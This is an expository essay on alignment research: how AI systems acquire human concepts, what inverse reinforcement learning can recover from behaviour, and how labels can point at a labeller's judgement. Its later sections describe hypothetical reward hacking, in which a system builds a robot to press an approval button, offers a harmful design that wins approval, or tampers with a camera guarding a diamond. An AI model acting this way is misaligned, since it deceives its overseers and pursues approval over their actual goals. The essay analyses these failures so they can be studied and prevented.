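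People differ in how far they generalise from one example. When Xu and Tenenbaum gave a single example of a new word, adults extended the word to 76% of the things that matched at the level of "dog", while preschool children extended it to only 31% in one experiment and 40% in another. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may have learned to generalise this way as a convention, from long experience of how people use words. If so, an adult who points to one Dalmatian and says "fep" can reasonably expect another adult to think of dogs in general, but shouldn't expect the same of a four-year-old.

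## If a learner already has human-like concepts, are a few examples enough?

An adult can learn the word "fep" from three Dalmatians because the adult already has concepts like "dog" and "Dalmatian" to choose from. An AI system that has learned about the world may be in a similar position. Suppose it has a million concepts, all equally plausible to it, and its trainer intends one of them. If each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, twenty labels are enough to identify the right one, because 2^20 is just over a million.

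Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a system that explores a simulated world until it has useful concepts for sorting bridges. People then show it a few good bridges. The examples only have to indicate which of its concepts people mean, not teach it what a good bridge is.

This can go wrong in three ways. The system may not have the intended concept, it may pick out a similar concept from the examples instead, or it may recognise the right concept and not act on it. Evidence that a system has a concept is much easier to find than evidence that the system will act on the concept.

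### Why different learners might share concepts

Some philosophers answer Moral Twin Earth with reference magnetism, an idea that draws on David Lewis's work in the 1980s. Lewis thought that the more natural a property is, the easier it is to refer to, whatever language people speak. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. For other properties, the longer their definition in those terms, the less natural they are, so "green" is more natural than "grue".

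Lewis was responding to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that the way people use words leaves what they refer to largely unsettled, because someone can always reinterpret the words of a theory so that it is still true. Adding "I mean the natural properties" wouldn't help, since Putnam could reinterpret "natural" too. Lewis replied that naturalness limits reference because of how the world is, not because speakers say it does.

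This favours "green" without relying on which words people grew up with, but it doesn't help much in choosing between "red" and "ripe" for strawberries. Defining either word in terms of particles would take an enormously long definition, and nobody knows which would be longer. Lewis's proposal is also about what words refer to, not how people learn them.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. By an abstraction he means a summary that leaves out most details and keeps what is useful for prediction. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticises the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. The main reason to expect this is that most details make no predictable difference at a distance. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to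 know how each of the cat's hairs is moving, but it does need to know where the cat is and which way it is going. A dog or a robot in the mouse's place would need the same information. However, the hypothesis is hard to test until someone specifies how wide a variety of systems it covers.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result for two learners, Alice and Bob. They make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them using different hidden variables. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

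- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: anyone can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose every crate of strawberries contains a single variety, and nothing else connects the top half of a crate with the bottom half. You can tell the variety from either half, and the halves are independent given the variety, so the variety is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any hidden variable Bob uses must determine the variety, provided that the halves are also independent given his variable (the mediation condition). His variable must then contain any information the halves share, and that includes the variety.

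They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, so each half must be enough to determine Alice's variable. Whether the top strawberry is bruised isn't a natural latent, because you can't tell from the bottom half of the crate.

The results still hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately. But some situations have no natural latent, and the proof assumes that Alice and Bob already divide the world into the same parts and agree on their predictions. The proof also shows only that Bob has enough information to reconstruct Alice's concept. He may not have a single concept that matches hers, and a trainer would still have to work out how to translate her concept into his.

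### Do trained models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think there is plenty of evidence of convergence, including how few examples babies need to learn a word. Researchers have also found what look like human concepts inside neural networks. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) draws on work that extracts a bilingual dictionary from language models without translated examples. This is possible because words have similar arrangements in different languages. If the words for "dog" and "cat" are close together in both languages, and far from the word for "Tuesday", a program can line up the two arrangements.

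In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They tested it on 1,024 captioned images. For each one, they listed the ten images most similar to it in a vision model's representations and the ten captions most similar to its caption in a language model's, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

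*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with the size of a network even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring the scores that arose by chance. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of how the models arrange the data overall, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours.

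However, the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the closest match to a car may be the only other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the share of matching neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a collection that dense, a vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. The share stayed stable when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, so the models agreed on broad categories but not on the details within them.

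Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reach different conclusions partly because some of their tests are stricter than others. The ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together, so matching them is harder. They also show that the shuffling correction can remove the trend in overall similarity because of how it treats the best-matching layers, and conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

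If a system's concepts broadly match ours, a trainer probably doesn't need to teach it what fruit is. But goals often depend on finer distinctions. A robot could share its owner's concept of a strawberry but group strawberries by colour, while the owner groups them by ripeness.

The reason models agree is also unclear. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models have no information about the world, so some of the similarity must come from their design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that three of four models grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. This suggests that the models' agreement depends on which words appear together in their training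 text.

If AI systems have human-like concepts because they learned from human writing, then learning about the world may not be enough to produce the same concepts. A trainer may not mind, since concepts learned from human writing could be more human than concepts a system discovered independently. But there is less reason to expect the concepts to match ours in situations that people have never written about.

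Agreement between models also doesn't show what their concepts are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, and warns that what the hypothesis counts as real representation may be a spurious correlation. Two models that had seen only red strawberries could agree perfectly about them without either having a concept of ripeness.

### Selecting the right concept

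Some evidence suggests that human-like concepts help systems learn values from people's judgements. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) collected people's judgements of written descriptions of actions on ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness, and trained AI agents to choose actions with rewards based on these judgements. The agents explored more safely and generalised better when their measure of similarity between actions matched people's.

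According to *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), models whose representations are either very similar to or very different from people's learn better from a few examples than models in between. Making a system's concepts somewhat more human could therefore make it worse at learning from examples.

Charlie Steiner, who also works on AI safety, has analysed why an AI system might learn the wrong concept from examples. He imagines a system that builds a detailed model of the world from unlabelled observations. People then show it a few examples of human values being satisfied, and it looks for what they have in common and tries to bring about more of it. Steiner finds this design appealing but expects it to fail badly, because the intended concept is only one of many that fit the examples about equally well.

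The system might include an irrelevant feature, as an image classifier can treat grass as part of what makes something a dog. It might miss a feature people take for granted. Or it might describe the examples at a different level of detail, without dividing the world into the people and objects its trainers had in mind. Learning from unlabelled observations reduces these errors in the same way extra data does, but those observations don't show which concept the trainers meant.

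Steiner looked for a solution in the philosophy of reference but was disappointed to find that philosophers mostly ask what a sentence refers to, not how a listener should work that out. He suggests that the system should reason about what people intend and which categories they use.

### When the person's concepts don't match the world

Reasoning about people's categories leads to what Wentworth calls the pointers problem. People care about things they can only infer. They want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft wants the name to be there, even though they would never find out if it wasn't.

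In Wentworth's formal version, a person chooses actions that maximise the expected value E[*u*(X)], where *u* measures how good things are and X stands for the variables in the person's model of the world. Nobody observes most of these variables directly. To help the person, an AI system has to find out what they correspond to in the world or in its own model.

A learner probably has a concept like our "tree", since anyone who studies a few trees can make good predictions about others. But suppose a person wants their ancestors' ghosts to be content. A system that adopts the person's model of the world will make bad predictions, while in a better model without ghosts, the goal is undefined. One reply is that an AI system would waste only a little effort on ghosts, as people do. That seems right for ghosts, but many mistaken concepts are partly right. A patient who wants a doctor to balance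 their humours also wants to be well, so a system that dropped the whole goal would neglect the patient's health.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies a simpler case, in which the person's picture of the world leaves something out. For example, if someone is standing in a bike lane, an observer who assumes that the person knows about bike lanes might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

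Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. The observer usually assumes that the person plans with the true dynamics, T, meaning the actual chances that each action leads to each result. Rane and colleagues allow the person to plan with a simplified version, T̃, which they call a construal. The observer then infers both at once from the recorded behaviour, ζ:

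P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. The gap in performance on the true task is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount rate, which sets how much future rewards count. The mismatch adds up the differences in the probabilities of each outcome. Suppose γ is 0.9, R_max is 1, and the person is wrong by five percentage points about whether a door will open. The mismatch is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so the gap could be as large as 9, when the highest possible total reward is 10. This is only an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

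Rane and colleagues therefore tested the idea in simulated mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The mazes contained blocks with notches that walkers could pass through, but some walkers treated every block as solid. One of these walkers preferred pink but saw a route to it in only one of three mazes, so it went to yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the method that also inferred the walker's construal of the maze correctly identified pink.

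The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. People's answers correlated more closely with the joint method's (0.97) than with the standard method's (0.76). These correlations provide only weak evidence because they come from four cases, but the standard method was clearly wrong in the difficult case.

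The experiment is good evidence that a learner can select the wrong goal if it ignores how a person sees the situation. It doesn't show how a learner would acquire the person's concepts, because the researchers supplied both possible views of the situation, one with notches and one without. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more features.

### Acting on the concept

Wentworth argues that the pointers problem would remain even if a very capable AI system understood what people mean by ordinary words. Suppose developers train a system to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person offers to press it in return for a fusion power generator design. The system may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. The system has the right concept and has connected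 it to the right words, but its training rewarded button presses.

Language models don't always use the information they have about concepts, either. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. People tend to mention feelings and other internal states, while the models relied more on word associations. For the kinds of properties listed for each word, the best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

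When the researchers instead asked models to rate nouns directly on qualities such as colour and taste, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level. The models therefore had much of the relevant information, but when they answered freely, they didn't use it as people do. The researchers also found internal features related to these qualities in two models. Strengthening those features made the models mention the corresponding kinds of property more often.

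These results are about associations, not about which things a concept applies to. Two people may agree about every case of justice even if the word makes one think of courtrooms and the other think of anger. But the results show that a model's good answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what it will do when it isn't asked.

### Are values as widely shared as "tree"?

Even "tree" has unclear boundaries. People may disagree about whether a sprouted acorn or a fallen log is a tree. Wentworth answers that a cluster can be precise without having sharp edges, just as a statistician can know the mean and variance of a group without knowing which group a borderline case belongs to. That is a good answer for prediction, but a robot told to protect trees still has to decide whether to protect a sprouted acorn.

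Wentworth thinks it at least 85% likely that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about, though he is less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. Any system that predicts human behaviour well will probably need concepts like "person", "pain" and "promise", but it doesn't need one correct view of how much a broken promise matters compared with someone's pain.

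A language model does need to predict what people write about such questions, so it will probably learn several concepts of good, perhaps including what produces the most happiness, what respects people's rights, what most people approve of, and what sounds good in an essay. The difficulty with values is then more likely to be too many candidate concepts than the lack of a suitable one. Steiner has raised a similar worry, that there may be too many natural abstractions that closely resemble each other.

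Randomly chosen examples are slow to separate concepts like these. If two concepts of fairness agree in 99% of everyday cases, a trainer who picks cases at random needs about 300 for a 95% chance of including one where they differ. That is much slower than the hoped-for rate, at which each label would rule out half of the candidates. A trainer who knows where the concepts differ can choose such a case deliberately, as with the acorn. But people who would accept the same ruling about an acorn may disagree about how to label a hard case about fairness, and the system will learn whichever concept fits the labels of the people its developers happened to ask.

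## How much of a person's goal can be recovered from watching what they do?

Developers can have a system watch people work instead of asking them to label cases. A robot that follows an experienced strawberry picker for a season will see thousands of decisions about which fruit to take, and the picker doesn't have to explain any of them. Developers can then use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the reward function that would explain the picker's behaviour.

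Even unlimited observation of a person's behaviour can't fully determine their reward function. Much of what remains unknown doesn't matter for a robot that will do the same job in the same place. But if the observer doesn't know how the person makes mistakes, the same behaviour can fit opposite goals.

### Working backwards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In its basic form, the observer knows four things:

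- the states, which are the situations the person can be in
- the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state
- the discount rate γ, which makes a reward *t* steps in the future count γ^*t* times as much as the same reward now
- the person's policy, meaning how they choose an action in each state

The observer then looks for a reward function that would make this policy the best one.

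Learning what a driver cares about is harder than copying their policy, but it makes it possible to find another route when a road closure makes the copied one useless. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of this approach. Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and route quality improved by 16–24%.

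Economists developed a closely related method for similar reasons. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data can't show directly what a much lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated what Danish car owners want and used that to calculate how they would respond to a lower tax.

### A reward of zero

If the picker's reward function gives zero for everything, every behaviour earns zero, so whatever the picker does is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that further observations can never rule out this reward function. Observation can't reveal the units of reward either. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and Amin and Singh think the difference matters no more than whether money is counted in dollars or cents.

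Ng and Russell avoided the zero reward by preferring a reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Later methods mostly assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and λ sets how noisy their choices are. Someone with a reward of zero would then pick fruit at random, so a picker who clearly favours some fruit must have another reward function.

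Noisy choices also show how much better one action is than another. If λ is 1 and the picker goes left 73% of the time and right 27%, going left is worth 1 more than going right. But the two totals could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100, because behaviour depends only on the difference between them. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives this as the reason many reward functions fit the same noisily rational behaviour.

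### Different rewards, same choices

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a way to change rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), and add this to the reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s*′:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose the picker can be in the field (A) or the packing shed (B), with γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. The changes in reward are:

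| Step | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in the field | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Go from the field to the shed | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 |
| Stay in the shed | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Go from the shed to the field | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

With these changes, the picker seems to love arriving at the shed, mildly dislike being there and hate leaving. Yet every plan that starts in the shed loses exactly 10 in total:

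- Staying forever loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
- Leaving at once and never returning loses 10.
- Staying for one step and then leaving for good loses 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

The total reward of a plan that starts in the field doesn't change. In general, the amount added for arriving at a state cancels the amount subtracted on the next step, so a plan's total changes only by −Φ of its starting state. All plans from the same start therefore change by the same amount and keep their ranking, so we can't tell from the picker's behaviour whether these added and subtracted amounts are part of the true reward.

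The 1999 paper was about reward shaping, which adds rewards to help a system learn faster, and it proved that other kinds of added reward can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that earned extra reward for riding towards its goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles 20–50 metres in radius.

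### When the ambiguity is harmless

A robot that works with the same picker, field and shed can safely use the shaped rewards, since they recommend the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ambiguities different kinds of evidence leave and which uses can tolerate them. Some of their results are:

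| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The policy of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The policy of someone who is noisily rational | Shaping terms, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Error-free comparisons of short pieces of behaviour | The scale, and in some environments how much better one step is than another |
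| Noisy comparisons of short pieces of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible events |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the rate of mistakes indicates how close the values are. This inference relies on the mistakes exactly following the formula assumed for them.

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if a system only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned. The ambiguity left by error-free comparisons is an exception. If a buyer always prefers fresh strawberries to frozen ones and frozen ones to bruised ones, those choices don't show whether the buyer would take frozen strawberries over an even chance of fresh or bruised ones.

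Ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose half the crates the picker sends to market arrive fresh and half arrive bruised, and the picker can't affect which. A reward of 10 for each fresh crate and 0 for each bruised one averages 5 per crate. The reverse also averages 5, so the picker would send the same crates under either reward. A robot with a better truck could deliver every crate fresh, but if it had learned the reversed reward, it would have a reason to bruise them.

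Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment works differently, evidence of this kind can place no constraint on the average reward for an action. The proof assumes that rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. This is realistic for most goals. People send fruit to market, for example, because of what they expect to happen there.

### Watching in more than one setting

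Observers can remove some of the ambiguity by watching people in different circumstances. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) first measure how much a single policy leaves open. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, the reward function has *n* × *k* numbers, but a noisily rational policy gives only *n* × (*k* − 1). The picker can stay or move in each of two places, so there are four rewards. The picker's policy gives two numbers, which leaves two degrees of freedom in the rewards.

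They then prove that observing two people with the same reward function but different discount rates can be enough to identify that function, up to adding a constant. In the field and shed example, the changes in the table no longer cancel out for a less patient picker, with γ = 0.5. Staying in the shed forever now loses 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while leaving for good still loses 10. The shaped rewards therefore favour the shed by 8, and this picker's behaviour would show that those rewards are wrong.

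Watching a person in two different environments can also be enough to recover their reward function. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the state the action leads to, adding shaping terms to the reward will still fit the person's behaviour in every environment, but those terms won't change which behaviour is optimal as long as the discount rate stays the same.

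These results are strong, but they hold only under demanding conditions. Both people must have exactly the same reward function, and the observer must know how patient and how noisy each of them is. The two settings must also differ in the right way, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of this condition that is easier to check. Cao and colleagues warn that even when these conditions are met, small errors in measuring behaviour may become large errors in the recovered reward.

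Watching one person in several environments is easier than finding two people with identical goals. Amin and Singh suggest asking a driver to cross different terrains, or rearranging a mouse's maze. If the observer can design any environment and the subject always acts optimally, a few well-chosen experiments identify the reward function, except that they can't determine its units or rule out that it is constant.

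*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these results to much more general sets of states and actions, proving that behaviour still identifies a reward function only up to shaping terms and the reward's values in cases that never occur. Researchers can still choose one reward function from those that fit the behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes conventions for doing this from econometrics and machine learning. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for reward functions with a simple structure, such as ones that are zero almost everywhere. Preferring simple rewards is reasonable if the person just wants to reach a door, but that preference comes from the researchers, not from the behaviour.

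### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the person turns a goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which includes all the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*).

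Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is strange enough. For every planner *p*, there is an opposite planner −*p* that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). It follows that:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

A picker who fills the basket with ripe strawberries may want ripe ones and be good at picking them, or may want unripe ones and always pick the wrong fruit. A robot that believed the second explanation and tried to help would pick unripe strawberries. Watching the picker on other farms wouldn't correct the robot, because both explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere.

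The second explanation sounds absurd, but it is about as simple as the first by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Two changes of sign turn one explanation into the other, so the programs are about equally long. Which is slightly shorter may depend on the programming language, much as the simplicity of "green" and "grue" depends on which words people start with.

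Some useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The picker wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- At every moment, the picker wants to do exactly what they are doing.
- At every moment, the picker wants not to do what they are doing, and always fails.

Any explanation of a person's behaviour has to reproduce that behaviour, and some explanations add almost nothing to a program that only reproduces it. An explanation that people would accept probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, it would have to describe how people will pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number, and how this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

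Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones. The near-tie in complexity between *R* and −*R* doesn't depend on that conjecture. It does assume a programming language in which operations like changing a sign are short, as they are in any ordinary language. So their main conclusion holds, and a preference for simplicity won't reliably find the person's goal.

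Opposite goals can fit the same action even if nobody is perverse. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. If she wants money, she is calling because the odds favor her. But she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be calling because his confidence makes her expect to lose.

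### Supplying the missing assumptions

People infer each other's goals every day, and they often agree. The main reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that an observer can make progress by assuming something about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and call such beliefs normative assumptions. Even a weak one, such as that practice usually makes people better at getting what they want, would rule out the idea that the picker wants unripe strawberries.

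According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried both adding details about human behaviour by hand and learning a model of it from data. The hand-written details often come from psychology. For instance, some researchers replace the standard formula, which discounts a reward by the same proportion for each extra step of delay, with hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay matters more when the reward is close. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that the main earlier results on what behaviour can reveal all assumed the standard formula.

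A person's bias can even make their goal easier to infer, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so only the optimist's behaviour reveals which reward is larger.

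Shah, Gundotra and colleagues compared learned and assumed models of a demonstrator's errors in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They tested systems on several kinds of demonstrator and measured how much reward each system could earn by planning with the reward function it had inferred. Assuming an optimal demonstrator worked badly when there was any noise, as did assuming a noisy demonstrator when there was none. Learning how the demonstrator planned worked better overall, though in some cases without noise, assuming an optimal demonstrator was still better. One likely reason is that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best place still shows where it is.

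More recent methods describe errors in finer detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers people's biases from their behaviour, taking their attention into account. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the assumed level of rationality vary between responses. If a question tends to mislead people, lowering the weight of every response to it would also discount those from people who avoided the mistake.

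Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that passively watching someone may not reveal whether they are biased. They model a person choosing among slot machines while an observer sees the choices but not the payouts. Suppose a machine pays out 60% of the time, and the player notices 90% of wins but mistakes 30% of losses for wins. The player perceives a payout rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66%, and so behaves exactly like an unbiased player whose machine pays out 66% of the time. In simulations, classifiers trained to tell biased players from unbiased ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

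The observer can do better by intervening, at least if the player has confirmation bias and so tends to overlook losses on a machine they believe in. When the observer makes that machine lose repeatedly, a biased player keeps playing it while an unbiased one gives up. After 16 forced losses, the next choices of biased and unbiased simulated players were almost completely different. This is good evidence that a well-chosen experiment can reveal what passive watching might miss. But the observer learns nothing about some fixed biases from forced losses. Biechy and colleagues also accept that real people would probably become frustrated or leave, and they say that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice.

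The details of these assumptions matter a great deal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that many models can't guarantee a good result if the observer is wrong about the discount rate or the effects of actions. In the shed example, rewards that fit perfectly for a picker with γ = 0.9 are misleading when γ is 0.5. Large errors aren't inevitable, as Google Maps' success with a fairly simple model of drivers suggests. Its routes also stay close to the trips it learned from.

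To test a model of people's mistakes, researchers need some cases in which they already know the person's goal. They can pay people to win a game, see what mistakes they make, and assume that they make similar mistakes when their goals are unknown. But the researchers must first assume that the players want the money. That is usually a safe assumption, but it comes from what people already believe about each other, or from asking the players, and not from the recorded moves alone.

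Some of these beliefs also vary from person to person. An experiment can measure how much more someone offers for chocolate after thinking of a high number, but it can't show which offer reflects what the chocolate is worth to them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational. Some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side, so a system that learned from their judgements could have inferred different goals depending on whether it asked before or after they heard the argument.

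## Does a labelled example point to the thing or to the labeller's judgement?

Labelling is a kind of behaviour. Someone who labels an object "strawberry" looks at it, forms an opinion and presses a button, and a system trained on the labels may learn about any of these steps. It may learn which objects are strawberries, or which objects this person takes for strawberries. When the person misjudges an object, the second concept fits the labels better.

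### From the strawberry to the button

The Arbital AI safety article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a hypothetical case in which developers want an AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To show the system what they mean, they have one person place various objects on the pedestal. A second person watches and presses a button when they see what looks like a strawberry.

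Each button press ends a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, someone puts it on the pedestal, and the second person sees it, judges it to be a strawberry and presses the button. Each link suggests a candidate concept, such as "things from strawberry farms", "strawberries", "things this person takes for strawberries" or "things that get the button pressed". These candidates mostly come from the sample's causes and effects, whereas those in the qua problem are the kinds a sample belongs to.

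Once the system is in use, it can choose how to achieve its goal. If it has learned "strawberries", it might buy one. If it has learned "things this person takes for strawberries", a realistic plastic one would also satisfy the goal. If it has learned "things that get the button pressed", it could build a small robot to press the button.

Suppose the training set has 100 cases, and three of the objects are plastic strawberries good enough to fool the person, who labels everything else correctly. The candidates then match this many labels:

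| Candidate concept | 97 ordinary cases | 3 convincing fakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| What the person takes for a strawberry | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Whatever gets the button pressed | 97 | 3 | 100 |

Without the fakes, all three concepts would fit the labels perfectly. Whether an object is a strawberry affects what the person thinks of it, but not the other way round. Because later steps already reflect the earlier ones, a concept nearer the button fits at least as well as an earlier one, provided the system understands the later steps. For example, if the person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, only "whatever gets the button pressed" fits that label.

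The table also assumes a system that can tell plastic from fruit. A system that can't would mistake the fakes for strawberries, as the person did, so the labels would not conflict with its classifications. Arbital points out that the problem may therefore appear only when a system becomes capable enough to understand the person's psychology. A training method could work well on weaker systems and then fail on a stronger one.

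### Why more labels don't help

More examples usually help to rule out unintended concepts. In this case, more labels from the same person count against the intended one.

Suppose 3% of the objects are still convincing fakes. A learner can keep "strawberries" as its hypothesis by assuming that the person presses the wrong button at random 3% of the time, which gives the 100 labels a probability of 0.97^97 × 0.03^3, or about 1 in 700,000. A learner that can predict the person's judgement gives the same labels a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, every hundred such labels multiply the odds in favour of the person's judgement by about 700,000. A learner that started out finding "strawberries" a million times as plausible would still slightly prefer "strawberries" after 100 labels. After 200, it would favour the person's judgement by about 500,000 to 1.

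The developers could add a supervisor who can overrule the button, but then the labels would depend on what the supervisor believes. Letting the system run its own experiments doesn't help either. If it puts a plastic strawberry on the pedestal to test whether it counts, the person presses the button, and the result supports the wrong concept.

Tests that rely on people's verdicts have the same weakness. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the share of a system's answers that people will mark as correct:

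*r* = *s*θ + α(1 − θ)

Here θ is the share of answers that are correct, *s* is the chance that people accept a correct answer, and α is the chance that they accept a wrong one. If θ is 70%, *s* is 95% and α is 40%, people will approve 78.5% of the answers. Suppose further training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people accept 90% of them. Approval rises to 93.5%, although the system gives no more correct answers than before. Developers can correct for this if they know *s* and α, but to measure them they need some cases where they can find out the truth another way.

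Labellers can make consistent mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines human labels for whether a text is faithful to its source. Under the strict definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole text unfaithful. But in most comparisons, the labels were closer to the average of the sentence scores than to the lowest score. A text with nine accurate sentences and one invented sentence would score well on average but fail the strict test. A model trained on such labels may learn that "faithful" means "mostly accurate".

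### Questions that people can't check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same ambiguity in a system that answers questions. Its hypothetical example is the SmartVault, a building in which an AI system protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show if the system follows a given plan. People watch the forecast video, and the system carries out plans whose videos they like.

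Some plans could produce a good video because someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so it must contain the information that something is wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a system to report such information.

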